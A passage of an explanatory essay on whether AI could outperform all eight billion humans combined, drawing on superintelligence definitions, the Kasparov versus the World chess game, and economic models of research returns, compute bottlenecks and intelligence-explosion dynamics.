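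Tripling AI computing capacity every year for five more years would be difficult. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1,100 watts for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that rate, the four billion H100-equivalents needed to match all human brains would draw about 4,500 gigawatts, more than the world's electricity supply. Eight billion brains run on about 160 gigawatts, or 20 watts each. More efficient chips will reduce the power needed, but money is also a constraint. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. Four more years at that pace would take annual spending above $8 trillion. Epoch doubts that such growth can last unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

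Even if the chips reached 8 × 10^24 operations a second, they would have matched humanity only in capacity.

### Ngo's (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines a *t*-AGI as a system that does better at most intellectual tasks than most experts who have time *t* for each task. A 1-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, a 1-hour AGI to diagnose patients and sit exams, and a 1-month AGI to write large programs and make new scientific discoveries.

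Ngo then adds the number of people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together on a task for time *t*. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The time limit applies only to the people, so a system that took ten years to beat what humanity did in one would still qualify. Genewein and colleagues are stricter and expect a superintelligence to finish perhaps ten times faster than the people it beats.

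Ngo stops at a year because he thinks people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. One commenter objects that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics takes longer than a year. Another points out that the physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second, but only because he has spent decades on the subject. Ngo replies that picking the exact questions an expert has studied is an unfair test. But the difficulty is hard to avoid when the comparison is with all eight billion people, because between them they have every skill that anyone alive has learned, and a year of their work draws on billions of lifetimes of experience.

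"Any group" also needs interpreting. If members may sit idle, a larger group can always do at least as well as any smaller group within it, because it can leave the work to its best members. Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with the best that people recruited from the entire population could achieve, whether as one individual or a team of the ideal size. To beat eight billion people at a task, a system therefore has to beat the best team among them, which might be a dozen people for a chess game and tens of thousands for a new airliner.

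Nobody can run Ngo's test directly, because eight billion people have never worked together on one task. Researchers could give the same task to groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people and extend the trend, but humanity is about eight million times larger than the biggest of those groups. They could also compare a system with past human attempts at unsolved problems. If it proved a theorem alone that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, it would have outperformed everyone who tried. But those mathematicians mostly worked separately, and humanity never put its full effort into the problem, so a well-organised human attempt might still do better than the system.

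Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. This bar is closer to what people have actually done, since whole research fields and large corporations are about this size and historians can look up what they achieved. The 2010 limit matters because people with unlimited technology could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A group of 50,000 would do 500,000 person-years of work, while Ngo's group would do 8 billion, or 16,000 times as much.

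They also consider a definition that doesn't involve a rival team. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it does practically as well alone as with a large group of humans helping it. An experimenter could test this by adding people gradually and seeing whether the results improve. Genewein and colleagues prefer their first definition, partly because this one could be much harder to meet. People might still improve the system's results long after it had surpassed any group working without it.

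### Kasparov versus the World

A 1999 chess game tested one mind against many on a small scale. Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join. He made a move every 48 hours, and the team then had 24 hours to choose a reply by popular vote. Four coaches, aged 14 to 19 and among the best young players in the world, recommended moves. Microsoft (1999), the host, counted more than 58,000 voters over four months, with participants from more than 75 countries.

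Far fewer people did the thinking. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the vote at about 5,000 and estimates that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The other 250 to 500 followed the discussion on the game's bulletin board, and 10 to 20 of them became its regular, respected analysts. Marko knew the board well because he edited a daily selection of its useful contributions.

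The 15-year-old coach Irina Krush connected these groups. She built a public "analysis tree", which the physicist Michael Nielsen describes in *Kasparov versus the World*. It was a branching record of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for each. Contributors could see which ideas had already been refuted, so they did not repeat the work. Stronger players, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began sending her their analysis. On the tenth move the team played her idea, which Kasparov called a great move, and it followed her recommendation every time from then until move 50.

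Kasparov won when 51% of voters chose to resign after his 62nd move. Later analysis indicated that the World could have drawn until move 54, when it advanced a pawn, as Krush and others on the board wanted. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended the queen move that would have saved the game. Thousands of people had been able to act on one plan because they trusted Krush, but that trust also led them to follow her mistake.

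The voting also had weaknesses. One member showed that he could cast 5% of the votes by himself. On move 58, Krush's advice reached voters too late because of a delayed email, although the position was already lost.

Nielsen concludes that large groups can solve creative problems far too hard for any one member. He has a good case, since Kasparov would normally have beaten Krush easily and said he spent more energy on this game than on any other. But a tournament player who commented on the essay gives most of the credit to Krush and Khalifman. He expects that three grandmasters, all clearly weaker than Kasparov, would be favourites to beat Kasparov at one move a day. The slow pace also reduced Kasparov's usual advantage considerably, because everyone could consult books and try out moves on a real board. Nielsen answers that many people made small contributions, which Krush brought together.

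A game between Krush alone and Kasparov under the same rules would settle this, but nobody arranged one. Kasparov also had help from advisers and chess programs, and he read the World Team's discussion during the game.

Later games show no simple relation between a team's size and its strength. In 2024 Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 players, as Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. The following year Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, was held to a draw by 143,000, according to Michigan Public (2025). That team came within 700 votes of giving away a piece on its fifth move. It cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, so the average member voted only three or four times.

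In chess, a system that can beat the best player has come close to beating everyone combined. Chess programs surpassed the best human player long ago. But a team has to agree on one move at a time, so a large team has little work to divide up. This makes chess poor evidence about designing an airliner, a job no individual could do alone but thousands of people can do by working on different parts at once.

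### When a system would pass each threshold

An AI workforce would surpass several smaller groups of people before it matched all eight billion. The table shows how long after parity it might pass each group if it grew fivefold a year. Parity is the point at which AI can do almost all the mental work of research. The two starting points come from the brain count and from the token-based estimate for OpenAI. Chan and colleagues say the leading AI companies employ thousands of people, which the table rounds to 10,000. The *UNESCO Science Report* (2021) counted the equivalent of 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018.

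| Group | People | Years after parity, starting from 100,000 | Years after parity, starting from 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a frontier AI company | Up to about 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The world's full-time researchers | 8.9 million | 2.8 | 0 |
| The world's labour force | 3.6 billion | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Everyone alive | 8.2 billion | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Only about one person in 900 is a full-time researcher, so an AI system could do more research than humanity does now even if it equaled only a small fraction of all human minds. It would take much longer to exceed the research people could do if billions of them trained as researchers.

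The table also assumes that AI is equally capable in every field, but AI reaches human level at different times in different fields. Computers passed humanity at arithmetic decades ago. If all eight billion people did one sum a second, a single H100 would do about 250,000 times as many operations. Programs later surpassed people at chess and Go. In mathematics, models now contribute to major proofs, while physical tasks such as making coffee remain much harder for AI. Fields also differ in size. A branch of mathematics may have 300 specialists, so a few hundred capable copies could exceed all human work in it, but matching the world's nearly 30 million nurses would take far more.

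A system would therefore surpass humanity, in the sense of victory, only when it passed people in the last important field. By then it might have been far ahead in other fields for years.

### The argument, premise by premise

The best argument that AI could beat any human group does not start with eight billion copies. Take the best team that people could form for some task, and replace each member with a copy of the model. The new team should do as well as the old one if four premises hold:

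1. One copy can do each member's intellectual work as well as that member.
2. The developer has enough chips and electricity to run a copy for each member.
3. The copies work together at least as well as the people did.
4. The copies have the tools, information and authority that the people had.

If the copies also think faster than people, the new team should beat the old one whenever thinking is what takes the time.

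The rest of the argument depends on the first premise, which is a forecast about future models and is not yet true. The best models still fail to meet a professional standard on most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and they make errors of judgment that an expert would not.

The second premise is easier to satisfy than "all of humanity" suggests. A developer needs tens of thousands of copies of a model to replace the team that designs an airliner, and existing hardware can probably run that many unless expert-level models turn out to need an extremely large amount of computing power. The developer would need billions of copies only to outdo people at everything at once.

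The third premise is doubtful for a reason that is easy to miss when we imagine replacing people with copies. Even if every copy is exactly as good as the person it replaces, the new team can be worse, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. But human teams are far from perfectly organised.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, disputes the fourth premise. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that most human ability lies outside the brain, in the language, books, tools and institutions that billions of people built up over thousands of years. On this view, it is civilisation as a whole that becomes more intelligent, and even a superhuman mind would be one more contributor.

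If Chollet is right, multiplying one brain by eight billion leaves out much of what makes humanity capable. The World Team's strength, for example, came partly from opening books, chess programs and Krush's analysis tree, which a count of the team's brains would not include.

The usual reply is that AI inherits much of this culture. Developers train models on a large part of what people have written, and agents can use the same software, databases and websites as office workers. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems might develop their own culture faster than people do, because copies can pass on what they learn without slow teaching.

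This reply is strong for knowledge that someone has written down, but weaker for knowledge that people acquire by working on something new. A commenter on Ngo's post helped design an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two he had developed concepts specific to the device that appeared nowhere on the internet, and he could see at once how changing one part would affect the others. He thought language models would need new breakthroughs to do the same. Ngo considered this a one-month task, which a 1-month AGI could do by definition. They disagree about whether such learning is a separate ability or will come as models handle longer tasks.

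Human institutions are harder for an AI system to acquire than books. A model can learn everything published about running a hospital, but that does not give it a licence, a building or the trust of patients. People can grant it access to these things, and companies already let agents use their files and tools. A system that relied on human hospitals, courts and power stations would then be part of the civilisation that Chollet describes. Whether it had exceeded humanity would depend on whether we credited those institutions to the people or to the machine.

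### What Kurzweil, Musk and Tegmark have claimed

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations a second, assuming 10^16 per brain and a rounded population of 10 billion. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, he predicted, the machines it built in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

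Spending on AI is already close to Kurzweil's trillion dollars, but computing is still far too expensive for his forecast. The AI chips sold in 2025 can perform roughly 3 × 10^22 operations a second, compared with the 10^35 he forecast for a year's production in 2045. To reach that figure at constant spending, a dollar would have to buy about four times as much computing each year as the year before, for 20 years. Epoch estimates that the computing a dollar buys in AI chips has historically grown by around 30% a year.

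Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. By the end of 2025, no system could outdo every individual person in every area. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk put the second milestone at 2030 or 2031. The world's chips, measured by their rated speed, would match all human brains at about that time if their total capacity kept tripling. But Musk gave no unit, so it is unclear whether he meant computation, finished work or something else.

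To explain superintelligence, Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, describes a cluster of AIs "smarter than all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us", which he says "would certainly count", in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026). He thinks people are getting close to being outsmarted, but in the interview he doesn't say when such a cluster might exist or how to measure its intelligence. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute tells CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near matching humans' general capabilities.

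Tegmark's example sets a higher bar than some definitions of superintelligence. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks. That could mean each human separately or all of them working together. A system that could outperform each physicist individually would fit the first meaning but might still do worse than a thousand physicists working together.

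## What more minds add to research

A thousand times as many researchers will not usually make research go a thousand times faster. Economists often describe the relationship with a single equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI research:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the technology, such as the amount of useful work a model gets out of each chip. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is the speed at which *A* improves. *E* is research effort, counted in human-equivalents. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and *β* (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

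If *A* stays the same and the workforce suddenly grows, only *λ* matters:

| *λ* | Pace with 2 times the researchers | Pace with 1,000 times | Pace with 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 178 times | 32,000 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work, which pushes *λ* below 1. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing, where twice as many workers, machines and buildings can produce at least twice as many goods, because a company can do the same thing twice. But two teams that write the same paper add no more to knowledge than one. Copies of one model may duplicate more work than people do because they think alike, or less because they can share results immediately.

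Chan and colleagues think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their present researchers. The pace would fall to about 32% of what it is now if *λ* is 0.5, and to 10% if *λ* is 1.

The effect of *β* appears over time. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

When *β* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate, unless research effort increases to compensate. Suppose *β* is 1, *λ* is 0.5, and a company's staff would double the quality of its technology in a year. If the company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers, it would improve the technology about 33-fold, or five doublings, in the first year. In the second year, the same workforce would double it only once more.

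In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly expects a surge in AI's abilities to speed up progress more at first than in the long run, because ideas have been getting harder to find both in computer chips and in the economy as a whole. A single increase in the number of researchers speeds up research temporarily, but the workforce has to keep growing to maintain that pace.

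### When researchers improve the researchers

AI research is unusual because its results can enlarge its own workforce. If researchers find a way to run a model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Those copies can then look for the next improvement.

Chan and colleagues model this loop by assuming that AI does all the research and that *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It rises as the technology improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, and falls if *λ* is smaller. Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

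*r* = *λ* ÷ *β*

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling requires:

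| Doubling | AI researchers at work | If each doubling needs 3 times as many papers | If each needs 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, where *r* is about 0.6, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows down. In the second, where *r* is about 1.7, the workforce grows faster, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the arithmetic gives infinite progress after eight months. Nobody expects that. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, although nobody knows how far off they are.

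Progress can also be very fast for a while even if it is slowing down. Forethought calculates that with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

To estimate how quickly real AI progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues use central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaged over the three areas, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. After nearly nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. This calculation assumes *r* stays the same and nothing else holds the research back.

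The average *λ* of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress almost 16,000 times faster, which would require extra researchers to make each other more productive instead of getting in each other's way. Halving both *λ* and *β* would leave *r* unchanged, but a tenfold acceleration would then take about 32 months instead of 17. So knowing *r* exactly would not be enough to predict how soon progress would become extremely fast.

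Acceleration could also come sooner than Chan and colleagues calculate, because they start from today's pace, while the first AI able to do all the research might immediately provide far more researchers than the company employs. Forethought roughly guesses that software efficiency would then double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month and the rest of Chan and colleagues' calculation held, progress would become another ten times faster in about four months.

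### How well anyone knows *r*

The central estimates of *r* are all above 1, but the evidence does not rule out values below 1. The three 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1. If *r* were 0.38, each doubling of *A* would require more than six times as much research effort as the last, and the loop would soon slow down.

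The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). In the subtitle, Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. Estimating *r* requires measuring how much research people did and how much the technology improved as a result. Ho and Whitfill measure the amount of research by counting the people who published papers in each area. That count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and it counts brilliant and mediocre researchers equally.

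Progress is just as difficult to measure. The estimates for AI use training efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently models run, which may not improve at the same rate. Companies also acquired far more chips during those years. Some software improvements work well only in very large models, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on having more chips. In that case, *r* would be lower than the historical data suggest if the number of chips stopped growing.

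Other omissions could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates ignore gains that developers make after the main training run, for example by giving a model better tools. They also treat every improvement as an increase in the number of researchers, although a better model might have ideas that no number of weaker ones would have. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this approach describes a "labour explosion", in which researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent.

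Estimates of *r* for other kinds of software vary widely. Forethought's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to use limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. Since AI research could resemble any of these, *r* seems more likely than not to be above 1 at first, but this is far from established.

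### The chips, data and people that research still needs

AI researchers need chips both to think and to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask what happens if the number of researchers rises sharply while the number of chips for experiments stays fixed.

How much extra researchers add depends on how easily they can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company uses *σ*% more computing power per researcher. When *σ* is above 1, extra researchers can largely compensate for scarce chips by designing better experiments and dropping unpromising ones early. When it is below 1, extra researchers eventually have nothing useful to do until an experiment finishes. Progress can then keep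 accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, partly because it would mean human researchers alone could keep progress accelerating.

The estimate of *σ* uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a *σ* of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and chips are good substitutes.

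But the models also grew. If a company has to test its ideas on models almost as large as its best one, each experiment now takes far more computing power than it did a decade ago. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size, they estimated *σ* at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

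Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of large experiments almost constant from the start.

More efficient software would not necessarily solve the problem. An experiment of a given size would need fewer chips, but the company could also train a more capable model on the same chips, so testing an idea at full scale would still take as many chips as before. Small experiments are a better solution. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size reliably predicts full-scale results, the company can run a thousand times as many tests. But to keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to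 get steadily better at making such predictions.

Even a firm limit on the speed of software progress could leave room for a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which researchers cannot fully make up for a lack of chips. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster, so a company could make 30 years of progress in one year.

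Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice problems and learn from whether their answers are right. AI research has a similar advantage, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Feedback can be slower in biology, where a model may have to wait for cells to grow.

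Finally, some research tasks may remain beyond AI for years, and extra copies do not help with a task that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes greater efficiency, which produces more AI research from the same chips, from greater capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share stopped shrinking, human researchers would eventually limit how fast research could go. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that additional computing power for AI researchers is worth less when it grows much faster than the human workforce.

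### How many researchers can work at once

Under the research equation, a company can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers, even when *λ* is 0.5. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. Even all the engineers in the world could not do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and probably start again several times.

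He therefore adds a ceiling to the equation. The number of researchers who can do useful work at one time depends on "parallelization technology", his term for the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide up a project and combine the results. A good simulator of the robot factory would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping the production line. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents could do the same for AI research. The equation then uses whichever is smaller:

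usable research effort = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that can work in parallel)

For example, a company that replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million AI researchers would have 10,000 times as many. With a *λ* of 0.5, its research would go 100 times faster. If only 200,000 of them could do useful work at once, that would be 100 times as many as before, and research would go ten times faster. The other 19.8 million would add nothing until somebody found a better way to organise the work.

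What happens to the feedback loop depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, all of which assume that *r* is high enough for an explosion in the usual model:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it never gets in the way, and progress accelerates as the usual model predicts.
- If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
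- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, AI may make progress permanently faster, but the pace does not keep increasing.

Past data cannot show which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than difficulty in coordinating them. If so, *r* reflects a world in which the ceiling was out of reach, and is weak evidence about a world with 20 million AI researchers.

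Replacing people with AI should considerably raise the ceiling on what more minds can add, because copies are easier to coordinate. But that gain would come only once, while the number of copies could keep doubling. Some work would also remain sequential. In a training run, for example, many calculations each need the result of the one before, and faster chips can speed up that sequence but adding more chips can't.

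To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Every group would start from the same point, so larger groups would not look worse merely because they had already used up the easy ideas. The experimenters could see when additional agents began to repeat each other's work, then test whether better coordination software let more of them contribute.

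Such an experiment would be much closer to research than the team tests on office work and Minecraft, where adding agents often stopped helping before teams reached ten. It would still cover only one well-defined problem with a clear score. A company's whole research programme also includes choosing which problems to work on. The programme may be harder to divide than a single problem, or easier, since a million researchers could pursue thousands of different projects.

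### How long each round takes

The usual equation also treats progress as continuous, as though each improvement took effect as soon as someone thought of it. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. A large training run alone can take three months or more.

Progress can grow without limit as a fixed date approaches, as in the second case of Forethought's example, only if the generation time, or the length of each round of improvement, shrinks quickly enough. Infinite progress would require infinitely many rounds, and these would all have to fit into a finite period. If the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, all the rounds together would take four years. But if every round took at least a week, only a limited number could fit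 into any finite period, so progress by any given date would be finite, however much each round improved the technology.

A minimum generation time can still allow enormous progress. In Forethought's example, efficiency first doubles after two months, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the software would become infinitely efficient after eight months. If no doubling could take less than half a month, efficiency would instead double 16 times in a year, making the software about 65,000 times as efficient as at the start.

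Ord thinks a realistic explosion might go through several phases. Progress would first accelerate as AI took over the work and the rounds became shorter. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off as the technology approached some limit. That limit might come from the available chips, the type of neural network or the training data, and it could be far below the most intelligent mind that physics allows.

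Ord also warns against trying to recognise an explosion from a few months of measurements. If a company's AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its progress would be accelerating, but continuing that pattern would never produce infinite growth. A measured *r* above 1 doesn't establish an explosion either, because *r* may change as the technology improves. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which show how quickly each improvement can feed into the next.

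AI research could be dangerous even without an infinite explosion. Ord gives the example of a steady tenfold acceleration, which would leave society one year to adapt to a decade's worth of progress.

### Sciences that need experiments

Most sciences depend on the physical world far more than AI research does. A biologist may think of an experiment in an afternoon and then wait months for the result. Amdahl's law, which limits the speed of a project with steps that must happen in order, also applies to work that AI cannot accelerate. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *S*,

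overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

As *S* approaches infinity, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). A project that is 90% thinking and 10% waiting can therefore go at most ten times faster, no matter how many minds work on it. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) gives an example in which AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, but the whole project goes only about 65% faster.

Jones's model is similar, but it also lets a laboratory move money from one task to another. Its main parameter describes how much a weak task holds back the rest. Jones uses the value −1 in many of his examples because an earlier study he co-wrote found it typical of hundreds of scientific fields. That study looked at teams of people, so the value may differ for machines.

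Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and the rest on people, and the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. People's tasks used to take two-thirds of the total time, so the research now goes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the machines' budget to people's tasks, which then get 1.5 times as much money. That speeds up the research by another factor of 1.5, making it 2.25 times as fast in total.

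Larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. With infinitely capable machines, the limits are as follows:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to make research ten times faster. If more than half of them can't be done on a computer, even Amodei's country of geniuses would not achieve that. The table is also optimistic because its "machines" include microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators, which more intelligence may not improve. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks and takes over none of the human ones, the limit in the first row drops from 2.25 to 1.44.

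Jones gives the example of his own field, economics, where a computer can do in a minute a calculation on a large data set that would take him a lifetime by hand. Economists rely on such calculations all the time, yet their understanding of the economy has not advanced millions of times faster. They still have to find good questions, get hold of the data and work out what caused what.

Jones's model predicts that a superintelligent system could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is almost all of the work. Jones expects a much smaller acceleration in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

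Amodei, whose phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" Jones borrows, accepts that other factors can limit what intelligence achieves, but argues that better minds also find better experiments. The 10% of a project spent waiting is unavoidable only with today's methods. If a better experiment gave the same information in half the time, the waiting would fall from 10% to 5% of the project's original length, and Amdahl's limit on the speedup would rise from 10 times to 20 times.

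This reply is convincing when scientists waste time on the wrong experiments. Imagine a company that tests ten drugs one after another, each for two years, and only the last one works. A system that picked the right drug first would cut the search from 20 years to two. But if doctors need two years to see whether patients stay healthy, choosing well can't shorten that last trial. To shorten it, the system would have to find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the patients' health, and proving that the sign does so might take years.

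In experimental science, the number of copies of an AI system matters less than how well they choose experiments, because copies that need the same equipment have to take turns. If a million copies share one microscope, a single copy that can identify the right experiment to run could contribute more than all the others combined.

### What AI had added by late 2026

AI has taken over a large share of the work at the companies that build it. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote less than a tenth of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

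These shares do not measure how much faster the research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. If programming takes a third of a researcher's time and AI instantly writes 80% of the code, the researcher gets at most 1.36 times as much done. The real gains could be smaller, because people have to check the results, or larger, because researchers may use AI to run experiments they would not otherwise have tried.

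Chan and colleagues conclude that AI had not yet increased productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching that point. They report that AI systems can now do some research tasks that take experts days, and have found better solutions than experts to one problem in AI safety. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have looser standards than the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

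Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so results in mathematics come closer to showing what additional thinking can do. Someone still has to check those results. Computers could verify the Riemann proof in a day because Alpöge and Claude had written it in Lean.

People take a long time to assess a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. If an AI system writes several hundred papers of such proofs at once, as an OpenAI model has done, human readers soon fall behind. A larger AI workforce would add to their backlog unless it also translated its proofs into a language that a computer can check.

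## What more minds add to planning

Planning means choosing actions before knowing how they will turn out. A planner has to form options, predict where each would lead, anticipate opponents' responses, choose one, and revise the plan as events unfold. A larger AI workforce would help with some of these steps much more than with others.

### Ten planners and a million

Suppose an energy ministry learns in October that a hostile neighbour may cut off its gas in January. Ten planners come up with 20 possible measures, such as filling storage tanks, renting an import terminal and paying factories to close for a week. Each measure can be included or left out, so there are 2^20 possible plans, or about a million. If each planner can assess five plans a day, they will assess 4,500 in 90 days, less than 0.5% of the total. A million AI copies working at the same pace would assess nearly all of them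 on the first morning. Extra minds therefore help a great deal with forming options, unless all the copies overlook the same measure.

More copies also help with prediction as long as there is more to read. The ministry could assign one copy to each large factory's records and others to shipping schedules and the neighbour's newspapers. Once they have read everything useful, further gains depend on judgment, such as recognising which past crisis this one resembles. Anticipating the neighbour's response also depends mostly on judgment. A million copies could each play the part of the neighbour's president, but if they share a mistaken view of what the president wants, they will all predict the wrong response.

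The more plans the ministry compares, the more it is likely to overestimate the one that looks best. Suppose all the plans would save the same amount, and the ministry's estimate for each has a typical random error of €100 million. The best-looking of ten plans will seem about €150 million better than it is, and the best-looking of a million will seem nearly €500 million better, because some of a million estimates are bound to be far too favourable. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and the remedy is more accurate estimates. The ministry also has to decide how many factory jobs to risk to keep homes warm, which is a question of values that it can't settle by forecasting.

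Speed matters most for revising the plan. If the gas supply stops, copies that think 50 times faster than people could do eight hours of step-by-step analysis in about ten minutes, though ships carrying replacement gas would take just as many days to arrive.

### What more search adds in chess

Researchers can measure the value of extra thinking most clearly in games by giving the same program more time and counting its wins. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 200 points above should score 76%.

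*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when their computing power grew about 100 million times. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had expected 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed. But programmers also found better methods during this period, so the 242-point figure probably includes some of the gains from those methods.

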